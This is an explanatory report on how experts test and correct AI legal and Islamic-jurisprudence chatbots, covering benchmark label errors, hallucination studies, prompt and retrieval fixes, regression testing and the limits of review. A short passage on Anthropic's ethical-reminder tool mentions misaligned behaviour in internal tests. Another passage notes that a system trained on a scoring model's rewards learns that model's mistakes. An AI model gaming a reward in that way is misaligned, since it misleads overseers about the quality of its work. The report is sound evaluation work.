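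A model ranking can be unreliable even if it barely changes after label corrections. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports new scores for 103 image-recognition models after such corrections. On one set of images, corrections by automatic judges changed the best model's accuracy by only 0.4 points and left the ranking almost the same, but the judges missed nearly all the errors that a human annotator found in that set.

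### Open correction or closed review

A small team of experts can check everything themselves instead of relying on a public message board. Faqihi, Bouzoubaa and colleagues (2026) did this for the Qur'an in *QAMAR*. Linguists reviewed the labels that software had given every word, in three rounds over more than 22 months, and settled disagreements in meetings. The Leeds corpus, which records more about each word, reached 98.7 per cent accuracy after 12 months online, but two annotators had already checked it before it went online.

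Faqihi and colleagues then compared the two datasets. They agreed on whether a word is a noun, a verb or a particle for 94.6 per cent of words, which leaves more than 4,000 differences. Dukes and colleagues' sampling had suggested that only about 1,000 words contained any error. Some of the differences are probably matters of definition, and others are plain mistakes, such as a wrong root for the word meaning "thing". Spelling matters too, because the Leeds corpus follows the traditional script of the Qur'an and *QAMAR* uses modern spelling. The two agreed on 85 per cent of roots overall, but on 92 per cent where a word has the same spelling in both scripts. Faqihi and colleagues treat their own dataset as the correct one, so their figures can't be used to estimate how many of the mistakes are theirs. An outside linguist could make a reasonable estimate by judging 200 of the differences without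 knowing which label came from which dataset.

Closed review can also be quick and cheap. *QuranMorph* (2025) reports that three linguists labelled the Qur'an in about 400 hours at $5 an hour. But outsiders can't easily tell what such a team did. Faqihi and colleagues describe the dataset as fully automated, and criticise it for giving more than one dictionary form for 13 per cent of words. A public log of the linguists' changes would have shown what they contributed.

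When a dataset is open to correction, volunteers correct the parts they know and care about. Atif and colleagues invited experts to submit corrections to FiqhQA, their test of the four Sunni schools, through its public repository. They knew the Hanafi school best and had already corrected several entries themselves. Four of the six models they tested in English scored highest on the Hanafi answers. GPT-4o, one of the four, scored 56 per cent on the Hanafi answers and 37 per cent on the Maliki ones. Atif and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had seen more Hanafi material in training. However, the same pattern could appear if the Hanafi reference answers contained fewer errors. To find out, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists would need to check their own schools' answers as carefully.

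Vandalism is easier to prevent than uneven coverage. Vandals can fill the Leeds site's message board with nonsense, but only editors can change the data. Projects can protect the wording of scripture even more strictly. *MASAQ* describes how experts compared Tanzil, a widely used digital text of the Qur'an, with a standard printed edition from Medina. The checks included checksums, which are numbers calculated from the text that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a letter or vowel mark. It makes sense to lock the source text and let people discuss only the notes and labels attached to it.

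Courts also control the wording of their opinions, so a lawyer who spots an error can write to the court but can't correct it. The US Supreme Court used to alter published opinions without announcing the changes, but since October 2015 its website has highlighted and dated each change. The maintainers of a dataset of judgments should therefore record which version of each opinion it contains and report suspected errors in the wording to the court.

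A public log of corrections to a test can put the right answers into the next model's training data, a risk that closed review avoids. So for questions that a team is keeping secret, the log should give only the question's number and the kind of mistake.

### Estimating the errors nobody has found

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose they check the same dataset and an expert throws out their false reports. The first reviewer has found 40 errors, the second has found 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer caught 20 of the first one's 40, or half. If the second reviewer catches half of all errors, the 30 on that list are half of the total:

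estimated total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together they have found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different errors, so about 10 remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The method assumes independence, meaning that the second reviewer is as likely to find an error the first found as one the first missed. In practice, some errors are much easier to see than others. Suppose the dataset contains 20 obvious errors, which both reviewers find, and 200 subtle ones, of which the first finds 20 and the second finds 10. By chance, they would share about one of the subtle errors. Their lists would again contain 40 and 30 errors, with 21 in common, and the formula would give a total of 57, when the true total is 220.

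Similar training causes the same problem, because two jurists who learned from the same manual will tend to miss the same errors, so the estimate is better read as a minimum. It is too high when reviewers concentrate on different parts of the dataset and so overlap less than they would by chance. The estimate is also unstable when the counts are small. With 15 errors in common instead of 20, the estimated total rises to 80 and the number unfound rises from 10 to 25.

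The formula can't be used if one reviewer corrects the data before the other sees it. The two annotators of the Leeds corpus worked in turn, so no error could appear on both lists. Correction logs are not a substitute for the formula. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* looked mainly at questions that one system had answered confidently but incorrectly, and it acknowledges that the error rate of the whole test remains unknown.

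A random sample can be used to estimate the number of errors without the independence assumption. Dukes and colleagues checked 3,000 words and found 1.3 per cent faulty, which implies between about 700 and 1,300 faulty words in the whole Qur'an, allowing for sampling error. The estimate still depends on the standard the checker uses. If the reference grammar contains a mistake, annotations that repeat it would count as correct, however large the sample.

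## Turning expert findings into changes in the system

Once a team has corrected its questions and reference answers, it can trust its list of the system's faults, but the list doesn't show which part of the system caused each fault. Suppose a housing chatbot tells a tenant in Glasgow that the landlord needs no reason to end the tenancy. The developers may never have told it to ask where a tenant lives, its search may have returned a page on English law, or the model may have misread the correct Scottish page. An instruction to ask for the tenant's location would help only in the first case.

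Developers can change five things:

| What they change | Faults it can mend | What the expert supplies | What to re-test most closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Missing caveats, wrong tone, failure to ask for a school or country | A rule in plain words, with answers that follow it and answers that break it | Questions to which the rule shouldn't apply |
| Texts the system searches | Missing, outdated or weak sources | The right text, its date, its authority and where it applies | Questions that relied on the texts removed |
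| Training data | Habits that persist whatever the instructions | A large set of checked examples | Other languages, schools and subjects |
| Refusal and hand-over rules | Answers that need facts or authority the system lacks | The kinds of question to decline, and who should take them | Harmless questions that the system now declines |
| Release | Serious faults that nothing else has cured | A list, written before the test, of errors that should stop a launch | Everything |

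### Finding where an answer went wrong

Legal research tools show why the diagnosis matters. Most use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford and Yale study of these tools, also looked for the causes of their errors. The researchers graded three products' answers to 202 questions by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or falsely claimed that a source supported a statement. They then compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the product had retrieved.

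| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinations involving a poor search | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving a source that didn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving faulty reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |

An error could have several causes, so the last three rows can add up to more than 100 per cent. On these figures, better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most, while Westlaw's tool often found useful documents but described them wrongly.

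A program that only checks whether citations exist would have missed many of these errors. Lexis+ AI presented *Arturo D.*, a California decision on car searches, as good law and cited the case that overruled it as support. Westlaw made a subtler error, sometimes stating a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspected that the software was removing citations to overruled cases after the model had written its answer. If so, a fix meant to keep out bad law left it in the answer and removed the citation a lawyer would need to check it.

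These results are out of date, and LexisNexis had already released a new version of its product before the paper came out. The Vals Legal AI Report tested legal research tools in October 2025, but key companies didn't take part, according to Artificial Lawyer, so it can't show whether their products have improved.

### Changing the instructions

A developer can rewrite a prompt in minutes, so it is usually the first repair a team tries. One common method is to add worked examples, which show the model a few questions with good answers. Elmahjub and colleagues ran *IslamicLegalBench* with and without them, and their abstract reports that only two of the nine models improved by more than 1 per cent. Their results table shows four:

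| Model | Change in overall score with worked examples (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.16 |
| GPT-5 | +2.23 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +1.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | +1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.31 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.44 |
| Grok-4 | −2.73 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −3.64 |

The paper's discussion lists only GPT-5 and Qwen3 as improved, and mistakenly includes Llama 3.1 8B, which gained the most, among the models that got worse. The broader conclusion still holds despite this error, because the average gain was only 0.13 points.

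Scores on some individual tasks changed more than that average. The nine models' average rose from 82 to 93 per cent on whether a named book covers a topic, where the right answer seems always to be yes, but fell from 31 to 26 per cent on listing the conditions of a contract. The number of false premises the models accepted also rose, from 171 to 187 out of 459 (37.25 to 40.74 per cent). Five models got worse on these questions, three got slightly better and GPT-5 stayed the same. Perhaps the examples taught some models to accept the premise of any question, which would help with the books and hurt with the false premises. The 16 extra mistakes, 12 of them from Grok-4 and DeepSeek R1, are weak evidence for a general rule, but they are a good reason to re-run the false-premise questions after any change to a prompt.

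Instructions did more for Beagle+, a chatbot that explains the law of British Columbia. People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) describes how three lawyers judged its answers to the same 42 questions under seven configurations in autumn 2023. The questions came from real people, and the team chose hard ones, including some that its websites didn't answer. The number of safe answers rose from 35 in the earliest version to 41 in the last. Some versions differed in several ways at once, so it's impossible to tell which change helped, but four comparisons isolate one change each.

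| The one change | Safe | Very unsafe | Very valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 35 → 41 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Less random wording (a lower "temperature") | 41 → 39 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 3 |
| Instructions to link to sources and write plainly | 41 → 40 | 1 → 0 | 1 → 10 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo | 40 → 41 | 0 → 1 | 10 → 25 |

The better model made the answers safer, and the new instructions made them more useful. Differences of one or two answers may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. The final version had the best totals, but it gave one very unsafe answer, while the previous version gave none. Before choosing between the two versions, the lawyers would need to read that answer and decide how much harm it could do.

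### A reminder in the middle of a task

Anthropic held a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation, and the discussion kept returning to the part other people play in moral development, such as a mentor who acts as an external conscience when someone is under pressure. The company then gave Claude a tool it could call partway through a task to get a short reminder of its own ethical commitments. Claude tended to call the tool just before consequential actions, often noting that it had a conflict of interest.

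When Anthropic built the tool into Claude's decision-making, misaligned behaviour became markedly less frequent on several internal tests, though the announcement gave no figures. Anthropic cautioned that it didn't yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect. It could find out by comparing the tool with one that returns neutral text, such as the date. If both reduced misbehaviour equally, little of the effect would be due to the scholars' idea of a conscience.

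The experiment shows that a conversation with experts can lead to a testable change in a system. It provides little evidence about legal or religious accuracy, because a model that recalls its commitment to honesty may still get Abu Hanifa's conditions for a forward sale wrong.

### Changing the texts the system searches

If the model lacks a fact, giving it the right text usually works better than telling it to be careful. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 3,810 questions in Arabic and English. Fanar-2-27B, an Arabic-focused model, got 48.7 per cent right from memory, 51.5 per cent with one search of the Qur'an before each answer, and 57.3 per cent when it could search repeatedly and open individual verses. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model that the team had trained on Islamic material, got 30.8, 38.9 and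 48.9 per cent under the same three conditions. Repeated searching increased its time per answer from half a second to about 3.5 seconds, an acceptable delay for a religious ruling.

Even the best system failed on more than four questions in ten. One likely reason is that its database held only the Qur'an's 6,236 verses. Inheritance and jurisprudence made up 44 per cent of the questions, and those answers may depend on a hadith or a jurist's reasoning. A mufti who read the failures could list the books the database lacks. The test also leaves out questions with several valid answers, so a high score wouldn't show that a system treats the schools of law fairly.

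A model can add claims that aren't in its database of approved texts. Alaska's courts found this with AVA, a chatbot for people settling a dead relative's estate. An early version suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school when asked where to get legal help, though Alaska has no law school, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026). The team responded by vetting all the source material in advance, and its lawyers turned court documents into pairs of questions and answers, as Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* describes.

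Experts can also improve search by labelling texts. For GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions from British government guidance, developers worked with content specialists to rank types of document so that current and relevant pages come up first. A religious service could label each hadith with its grade and each ruling with its school and date. People will ask about overruled judgments, so these should stay in the database, each labelled with the case that overruled it.

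The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) also rules out fixes aimed at a single question, because the system covers hundreds of thousands of pages. As with corrections to a dataset, a reported error should prompt a search for others of the same kind.

### Further training

Extra training can change habits that instructions don't, but it can also damage other abilities. Bhatia and colleagues trained three models on 25,000 examples of reasoning from Islamic texts, which the paper mostly describes as Arabic. Fanar-1-9B's Arabic score rose from 34.5 to 40.8 per cent, but its English score fell from 36.3 to 32.1. ALLaM-7B also gained in Arabic and lost a little in English, while Qwen3-4B improved in both. The averages for Fanar and ALLaM still rose, so a team that looked only at the average would have released a system that served English speakers worse. Adding retrieval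 later raised Fanar's English score only to 34.5.

The team then trained the models further, using another language model's scores as the reward. An expert needs to check the scoring model before training starts, because the system will learn to produce whatever that model rewards, including mistakes. The examples need checking too. Language models generated both Bhatia and colleagues' examples and the dialogues that the Notre Dame team used unchecked. Because of these risks, training is best kept for faults that remain after the instructions and the texts have been changed.

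### Narrowing the scope or delaying release

Some faults are easier to prevent by leaving out a feature than to fix. Garfield, the first law firm in England and Wales to provide its services through AI, helps businesses recover unpaid debts. The SRA, which regulates solicitors, approved the firm on the basis that the system cannot propose case law. This restriction removes a useful feature, but it eliminates the risk of invented cases. Clients must also approve each step, and named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces.

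GOV.UK Chat sorts questions before answering them, and treats a request for advice differently from a question that published guidance can answer. When the guidance covers only part of a question, the system gives a partial answer and points to the most relevant page, which loses fewer users than a refusal. An expert should still read a sample of the questions the system refuses, because a rule meant to stop it from declaring people divorced may also stop it from explaining what divorce is.

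Alaska's courts planned to build AVA in three months, but it took well over a year, and the version they released in January 2026 was more modest than planned. Stacey Marz, the courts' administrative director, had wanted AVA to do what the staff of a telephone helpline do, but told NBC News that the team wasn't confident a chatbot could, because some answers were inaccurate or incomplete. A team will find it easier to delay or scale back a system if its experts have agreed beforehand which errors should stop a launch, because after a year of work almost any fault can look tolerable.

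### Re-running past failures

Any repair can break something else, so a team needs to run the same set of questions after each change. AVA's team began with 91 questions and found that marking all the answers took too long. It cut the list to 16, according to NBC News, or 15, according to the podcast Court Leader's Advantage (2026). The shorter list includes questions that AVA had got wrong, complicated questions, and basic questions that people are likely to ask often.

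The machine's time wasn't the problem. Under one setup, 20 questions cost about 11 cents, so all 91 would have cost about 50 cents. At five minutes an answer, though, an expert would need about seven and a half hours to mark 91 answers and only 80 minutes to mark 16. A team could keep the longer list by running everything and giving the expert only the high-risk answers and those whose substance has changed. It could do this as follows:

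1. Add each new failure to the set, along with a rewording of it and a similar question that the system already answers correctly.
2. Make one change at a time, and run the whole set three times before and after it.
3. List the answers that went from wrong to right and those that went from right to wrong.
4. Have an expert read every answer on the second list, and don't release the change if any of them could do serious harm.
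5. Every few months, test the system on new questions that the developers haven't seen.

The list of broken answers matters because a total score doesn't show them. A change that fixes six answers and breaks four raises the score by two, but one of the four may be about whether a couple are still married. Bhatia and colleagues' breakdown of repeated searching, for example, covers 36 answers that it rescued, 24 of which the simpler system hadn't attempted, but doesn't count the answers it spoiled. The fresh questions are needed because developers who work from the same failures for a year may end up with a system that is good at little else.

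GOV.UK Chat's developers apply a similar rule. They judge the system on six criteria, including accuracy, completeness and reliability, and each change should improve at least one without making any of the others worse.

### Experts and live answers

No fixed set of questions covers everything people ask, so experts also need to see real conversations. Several legal services began by checking all of them. When People's Law School published *Beagle+ is generating attention*, lawyers had reviewed every Beagle+ conversation, and the organisation was also trying out automatic assessment. Garfield's founder, Philip Young, told the Law Gazette that he was personally checking every output, which couldn't continue if the service became popular. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that he planned to move to sampling based on risk.

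At Citizens Advice, a network of British charities, a tool called Caddy drafts replies for advisers who are helping clients. An expert supervisor approves, edits or rejects each draft before it reaches the client. In a randomised trial, 80 per cent of the drafts were good enough to pass on unrevised, and the whole process took about four minutes, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Caddy*. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* puts the earlier wait at ten minutes. It also treats the 80 per cent as an accuracy rate, which may overstate accuracy because a busy supervisor can approve a mistake. Some advisers still found the wait too long and wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves.

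A smaller service could combine these approaches. The times below are starting points.

| Answer | When an expert sees it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage, divorce, child custody, eviction or a court deadline | Before the user does | Four working hours, or sooner if the user's own deadline is closer |
| A user or automatic monitor reports a serious error | After the user does | One working day, with the topic switched off meanwhile |
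| Any high-risk topic after a change of model | Before the user does, for the first month | Four working hours |
| A random sample of 50 ordinary answers a month | After the user does | Two weeks |

If no expert replies within the time limit, the system should tell the user so and say where else to go. It should never release the draft by default.

These limits determine how many experts the service needs. If it has 120 conversations a day and holds back 5 per cent of its answers, its experts will receive six a day. At 15 minutes each, that is 45 hours a month, or nine hours each for five people, on a rota with someone always on duty. A service that can't staff the rota should decline the topics that need expert review.

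Some changes warrant a re-test even if nobody has complained. Model suppliers retire old versions, and AVA's developer, Tom Martin, expects to make regular checks as this happens. Beagle+ has moved from GPT-4 to ChatGPT-5.4, according to People's Law School's *Beagle+*. Changes to the texts matter just as much. Volunteer lawyers review the organisation's websites, but the chatbot can't use a correction until the next export to its database, so the re-test should come after the export.

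When the law changes, an expert should identify the affected questions and the date from which each new answer applies. In October 2025, Parliament passed the Act ending no-reason evictions in England, but the government set 1 May 2026 as the start date for private tenancies. A chatbot updated on the day the Act passed would have misled tenants for six months. A new fatwa usually doesn't replace older opinions, so the expert should record which body issued it and for whom, and the system should present it beside the other recognised positions. Some rulings change on a known timetable. Many religious councils announce the cash value of zakat al-fitr every year, so a service that quotes the amount should re-test that answer before each Ramadan.

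## What expert review cannot show

A team can re-test its system after every change and still not know how many serious errors remain. Two muftis could read 140 of a chatbot's answers, the number that experts marked for *IslamicLegalBench*, and find no serious errors. If the chatbot is heavily used, it could still give thousands of seriously wrong answers a year.

### Rare errors

If the true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of drawing 140 good answers in a row is (1 − p)¹⁴⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 2.1 per cent, so the muftis can rule out only higher rates with 95 per cent confidence. The statistical rule of three gives about the same limit by dividing three by the size of a sample with no errors, in this case 140. An error rate at that limit would mean about 21,000 bad answers in a million.

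Lower limits quickly become expensive.

| Answers read, none seriously wrong | Highest plausible error rate | Expert time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 2.1% | 12 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2,500 hours |

A single serious error among the 140 would raise the limit to more than 3 per cent.

The rule works only if the team draws the answers at random from the ones people receive. Test questions that experts wrote are not a random sample of what users ask, and may be harder or easier. The rule's result also does not apply to a new version of the system.

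Random samples often miss errors that cluster in one subject. Suppose one conversation in 100 is about divorce, and the chatbot gets a fifth of those seriously wrong. A random sample of 140 would include one or two conversations about divorce on average, and would contain none of the wrong answers about three times in four. If a mufti read 20 answers about divorce instead, the chance of finding no serious errors would be about 1 per cent.

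Targeted tests can also set a tighter limit on errors where they do most harm. If 140 randomly chosen answers about divorce were all sound, at most about 2.1 per cent of divorce answers would be wrong, or 210 in every million conversations of all kinds. The team would still need to test other subjects before drawing any conclusions about the whole service.

All these figures hold only if the reader notices every serious error. If the muftis notice only seven in ten, the limit for 140 clean answers rises from 2.1 to about 3.1 per cent.

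### Mistakes that professionals miss

Courts provide the most public record of missed errors. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented, mostly fake citations. It listed 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by then. Charlotin credits the decline mainly to better models and tools, and doesn't consider the problem a major one.

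The number of cases in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a poor measure of how often professionals rely on invented material. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. But the count also leaves out fakes that nobody noticed, because a case is generally included only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material.

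The reason for the fall is also uncertain. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that Princeton researchers gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and found that newer models still invent material, often more than older ones did. If this is right, part of the fall may come from people checking more carefully or using better tools than the free models.

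Legal professionals do miss invented cases and quotations, even when they have every reason to look. In *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, roughly half the cases in a lawyer's brief either didn't exist or carried the name of the wrong court. The judges fined the lawyer $5,000 and asked the government's lawyer at the hearing whether opposing counsel should have noticed, according to UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*. Opposing lawyers are evidently a less reliable check than *Mata v. Avianca* might suggest. Judges miss errors like these too. Cronkite News (2025) reported that a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in July 2025 after a lawyer pointed out that it contained invented quotations and misstated earlier rulings.

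Academic reviewers also miss invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and estimated that the papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented references. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them.

A fake citation is the easiest error to catch. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026), who works at a New York appeals court, points out that reviewers struggle much more with misread sources and omissions. Nothing in a legal draft shows that it lacks the leading case, so the reviewer has to redo the research to find out. A mufti could also read a fluent paragraph on forward sales and not notice that it leaves out a condition. Williams found that studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools make errors, but not how often reviewers notice them.

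The closest experiment used about 100 law students. At an early stage, those who used AI to synthesise their sources did 50 to 70 per cent better than those who didn't. In the last stage, all the students revised a legal memo with AI. Weak memos often improved, but some of the strongest got worse, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. Some capable students had therefore accepted changes they should have rejected. Practising lawyers might reject more of the bad changes, but the experiment didn't include any.

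Software can take over some of the checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted citation errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 found 84.4 per cent of them, but its F1 score, which also counts false alarms, was only 55 per cent, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. All five models they tested had trouble with subtle errors, which human reviewers also find hardest.

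A team can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding a few faulty answers to each batch, such as one with an invented hadith, one that misreads a genuine verse and one that omits a condition. After several batches, the team will know roughly what share of each kind the reviewers notice. It should tell reviewers beforehand that some answers contain planted errors, and remove those answers before anything reaches the public. The practice may also keep reviewers alert. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had come across a fake citation said they checked more often.

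### Deference and blind review

Reviewers may also suspect that an answer is wrong but defer to the machine. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes experiments modelled on drone warfare in which volunteers decided whether images showed civilians or enemy fighters, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The volunteers were mostly right at first but changed their minds in most cases where the robot disagreed.

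Incentives and warnings help only a little. Researchers at the Wharton School gave people feedback after each task and cash for correct answers, which reduced their deference to faulty AI but did not end it. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and is unreliable at complex maths. The warning made students more likely to check the summaries but had no significant effect on how often they checked the maths.

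Experts may defer less than these volunteers, who weren't reviewing work in a field they had practised for years. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites one study in which judges followed a risk score's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, though some of them presumably agreed with the score anyway. Other studies found that judges often overrode such advice. But a chatbot's advice may be harder to reject than a risk score, because it comes with an argument and sources.

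Blind review removes one cause of deference by hiding who wrote each answer. In an American study, 16 law professors wrote 40 questions that students might ask about contract law, along with their own answers. They then compared answers without knowing whether each came from AI or a colleague. The researchers matched the AI's answers to the professors' in length and structure so that the format wouldn't reveal the source. The professors preferred the AI's answer in 75 per cent of nearly 3,000 comparisons, according to Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026). The professors flagged 3.5 per cent of the AI's answers as potentially harmful to students' learning, compared with 12 per cent of their colleagues'.

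Deference to a machine can hardly explain that result. The result also suggests that unblinded experts could be too hard on AI as well as too easy. But good prose can still sway reviewers who don't know who wrote an answer. As Williams notes, the study measured which answers professors preferred and had no independent standard of correctness, so they might still have preferred a polished answer with a subtle mistake.

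For high-risk answers, an expert should therefore read the question and note the points a good answer must include before seeing the chatbot's answer. They should then mark the answer before seeing the automatic judge's mark. This takes longer than five minutes, but it helps the expert notice what the answer leaves out.

### When the expert's answer is wrong

Auditors have found many faulty reference answers in benchmarks, and strong models can now expose mistakes that experts missed in their own work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The team had at first marked several of these 49 answers wrong, but the specialists then rechecked their own solutions and found subtle errors.

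Two other problems didn't fully specify which conventions to use, so the team accepted each convention the agents chose. A question about zakat al-fitr is underspecified in the same way if it doesn't name a school of law.

Physicists can settle such a dispute by redoing the calculation, but in law and religion this works for only some disputes. Two jurists can recalculate an inheritance once they agree on the school. They can also check the *Hidaya* to see whether Abu Hanifa required the parties to name a place of delivery, but they can't calculate whether an angry husband meant what he said.

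An experiment with judges shows how hard it can be to say what the right answer is. For *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The four versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Sympathy was legally irrelevant, but it influenced the judges. GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, much as law students had done. Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), reports that other leading models behaved similarly. It also describes a different experiment in which judges again paid little attention to the law, though sympathy didn't sway them either.

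A team that used the judges' decisions as its reference answers would have marked GPT-4o wrong for following precedent. Some lawyers would say the judges were wrong, and others that experienced judges know when a rule leads to injustice. The team can avoid taking sides by making the question more precise. If it asks what the law requires, the reference answer should come from the precedents. If it asks what a court is likely to do, which is often what a tenant deciding whether to sue needs to know, the judges' behaviour is the better guide. A mufti's answer, by contrast, concerns what God requires, and no later event will show other people whether it was right.

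When a strong model contradicts a reference answer, the team should send both answers to a second jurist of the same school without revealing which is the model's. If the jurist finds that the model cited a passage the first expert overlooked, the team should correct the reference answer. If the model instead offered a new reading of a well-known passage, the team should keep the reference answer and record the objection. An argument doesn't become a Hanafi position until Hanafi jurists adopt it, just as a new reading of a statute doesn't bind anyone until a court accepts it. The second jurist may also be wrong. Even the Legal Track's final authority reversed some of her own rulings when she saw the documents again.

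### Tidy questions and real ones

A chatbot could get full marks from expert reviewers and still give a user false reassurance, because experts usually mark answers to complete questions, such as "Under Hanafi law, does a divorce take effect if the husband pronounces it in extreme anger?" A worried wife might instead type, "he said it again last night, he was shouting, now he says sorry. are we ok". The most important word may be "again", since after a third divorce Sunni law doesn't allow the couple simply to resume their marriage. She also leaves out most of what a mufti would ask about, including whether she feels safe.

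Longer conversations also give the system more chances to make a serious error. If each answer has a 2 per cent chance of containing one, a conversation with ten answers has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one. This assumes that the errors are independent, but in practice one early mistake, such as assuming the wrong school, may make all the later answers wrong.

The best evidence on what people do with legal answers from AI comes from Reddit. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 153 accounts by people who had used AI for real legal problems, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. Most accounts didn't mention checking the advice. A minority compared several models, and some asked other Reddit users to criticise the advice before acting on it. The researchers conclude that people mostly relied on advice because it read like a lawyer's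 and reassured them.

Some people may have checked the AI's answers without mentioning it, and people who post about their legal problems aren't typical of everyone who has them. The accounts still show that a set of legal questions covers little of what people use AI for. They also used it to draft letters, review documents, plan strategy and get emotional support. An expert who marks answers only on the law won't notice when a kind, confident tone has persuaded someone not to check them.

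Much less is known about people who ask AI systems about religion. *Failure Modes for Large Language Models in Islamic Legal Reasoning* estimates that millions of Muslims consult language models for legal guidance, but researchers don't seem to have followed any of them to see what they did with the answers. The hand-sorted sample of Ansari's conversations at least shows what people ask about.

Even a correct answer may fail if the reader can't see the choices behind it. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025), in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, say that users need to notice when AI has made an important choice for them and know enough to judge it. They cite research in which people often deferred to a language model's legal advice even when they could tell it from a human's, so a label saying "written by AI" is a weak safeguard.

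A service can cheaply test whether ordinary users understand an answer by showing it to ten of them and asking which school it follows, what it leaves open and what they would do next. With users' consent, it could also remove identifying details from 50 whole conversations every three months and have experts mark them. A month after each conversation, staff could ask the user whether they acted on the advice and whether they spoke to anyone else first.

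### What an endorsement adds

A Hanafi mufti can confirm that an answer matches Hanafi teaching, but other Hanafis may follow a different mufti. Approving the answer also doesn't settle whether a machine may deliver it as a ruling, which Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta says is not permitted.

Once a scholar's name is on a product, people may trust it on subjects the scholar never checked. New York's courts have a similar problem with the AI tools they approve for staff. Williams explains that approval means a tool is safe to use, but not that it suits any particular task. A clerk could easily take "approved" to mean "accurate", and a worshipper could misread a mufti's endorsement in the same way.

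An endorsement could even do harm by making an improved system seem safer than it is. Suppose review cuts the rate of serious errors from 5 to 3 per cent, but many users conclude from the endorsement that they no longer need to ask an imam before acting. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that the imam catches every error.

| | Unreviewed | Reviewed and endorsed |
|---|---|---|
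| Answers with a serious error | 5% | 3% |
| Users who ask an imam before acting | 60% | 20% |
| Users in every 1,000 who act on a serious error | 20 | 24 |

Defenders of endorsement reply that people will use unreviewed systems anyway. They have a good case if few people check now. If nobody checked, with or without an endorsement, review would reduce the number of people acting on a serious error from 50 to 30. The Reddit accounts suggest that many people already do almost no checking. Many of them also have no expert to turn to. Owens and colleagues cite a Legal Services Corporation report which found that low-income Americans get no help or too little with 92 per cent of their civil legal problems.

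The reply is a strong argument for reviewing these systems, but a weaker one for endorsing them without conditions. People who already use a general chatbot will probably be better off with a reviewed one. The risk falls mainly on people who would have asked a mufti or a lawyer, but use the chatbot instead because someone they respect endorsed it.

Rabbinic agencies certify named products from named factories as kosher, reinspect them, and issue certificates that expire. A chatbot's endorsement could be just as specific: "In November 2026, two Hanafi muftis checked 140 randomly chosen answers about prayer and fasting from version 3 of this service. They found no serious errors, but about 1 answer in 50 could still be seriously wrong. They did not check answers about marriage or money." When the service moves to version 4, it should take the statement down until the muftis have checked the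 new version.
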